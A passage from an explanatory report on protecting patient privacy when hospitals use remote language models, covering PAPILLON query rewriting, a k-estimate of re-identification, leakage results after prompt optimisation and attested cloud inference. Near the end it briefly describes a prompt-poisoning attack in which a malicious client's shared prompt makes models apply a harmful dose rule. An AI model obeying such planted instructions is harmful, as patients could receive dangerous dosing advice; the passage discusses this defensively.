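PAPILLON combines a trusted local model with a stronger remote one. The local model rewrites the user's question to leave out private details, sends the new version to the remote model, and adapts the answer to the original question. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (Li, Yu and Hirschberg, 2026) reports that PAPILLON with Llama-3.1-8B maintained answer quality on 85.5% of questions and leaked 7.5% of the private information.

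Their own version adds a measure for patients who are identifiable without a name. It estimates k, the number of people who match everything the text discloses. Suppose that 500,000 people live near Hospital A, that 1% of them are women over 85, that 2% of those women have severe kidney disease, and that 5% of that group take a certain drug. Then

k = 500,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 5

A question that mentions only these facts and the region narrows the possible patients to about five people. In Li and colleagues' system, a language model estimates the percentages from its general knowledge, and they did not check its estimates against real population statistics.

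They optimised PAPILLON's prompts to improve both answer quality and k, then tested the system on separate questions. The table shows average scores out of 100 before and after optimisation:

| Local model | Answer quality | Private information leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38 → 48 | 44 → 33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54 → 67 | 29 → 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75 → 83 | 25 → 36 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 27 → 46 | 55 → 62 |
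| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 47 → 65 | 54 → 63 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 83 → 80 | 35 → 67 |

Leakage rose for four of the six models, probably because Li and colleagues left direct leakage of personal details out of the optimisation target and the scores for k hardly changed, so answer quality dominated the optimisation. If a hospital optimises a privacy prompt with a score that does not penalise leaks, the optimiser may improve answers by letting more private details through.

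Rewriting a patient's notes afresh for every call creates a further risk. If each rewrite had an independent 7.5% chance of leaking a particular detail, there would be a 54% chance that at least one of ten rewrites leaked it. Hospital A should therefore rewrite each record once, check the result and reuse it in every call. It also has to remove private details from the correct answers and the criticism.

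A hospital could remove names and account numbers with the open-weight model described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). Clinical details are harder to remove, because the remote model cannot assess whether metformin is safe without the kidney results. Delegation works best when the answer does not depend on the private details in the question, but answers to medical questions often do.

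### Private inference in the cloud

A provider can also run a large model in an environment that its own staff cannot inspect, using the attestation described earlier for a protected merge. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that runs Gemini models this way for features on Google's devices. The parts on ordinary processors use AMD's protected hardware. The model runs on Google's AI chips, on a platform that gives administrators no access to running programs. Outside companies relay the traffic so that Google cannot link a request to a user's network address.

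Users still have to trust Google a good deal. Google makes the AI chips, decides which software is authorised, and checks each server against internal reference values. An outside auditor reviewed the design, and Google publishes fingerprints of the server programs, but at launch independent experts could not yet inspect the attestation evidence. Google planned to allow this later. Google built the system for its own features, so the hospitals would need a comparable service that accepts their prompts.

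Attestation could help with integrity as well as confidentiality. If the fingerprint covered the model's weights and the hospitals could check it, the provider could not secretly substitute a cheaper model. But if Google alone decides what counts as authorised, the hospitals learn only that they are using a model Google approved.

| Protection | Whom the hospital still has to trust | What it protects against the provider |
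|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | The provider | Confidentiality only, after the call |
| Local open-weight model | The model's developer and the hospital's own staff | Confidentiality and integrity |
| PAPILLON-style delegation | The local model, and the provider with whatever leaks | Confidentiality only |
| Attested private inference | The hardware makers and whoever approves the software | Confidentiality, and integrity if customers can verify the exact model |

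Neither these measures nor using several providers would stop a malicious client, because the harmful instruction reaches the model in the prompt that the hospital itself chose to use. An honest provider running the right model would still apply Hospital C's dose rule. Running the model in the hospital would not help either, because the model would receive the same prompt. The attack by Liao and colleagues also worked on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model that a well-equipped hospital could run itself.

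Strong privacy can even make such an attack harder to investigate, because a provider that keeps no logs cannot help establish when the harmful rule first appeared. The hospitals should therefore keep their own copies of every global prompt, with the date and round, on machines that neither the server nor the provider controls.
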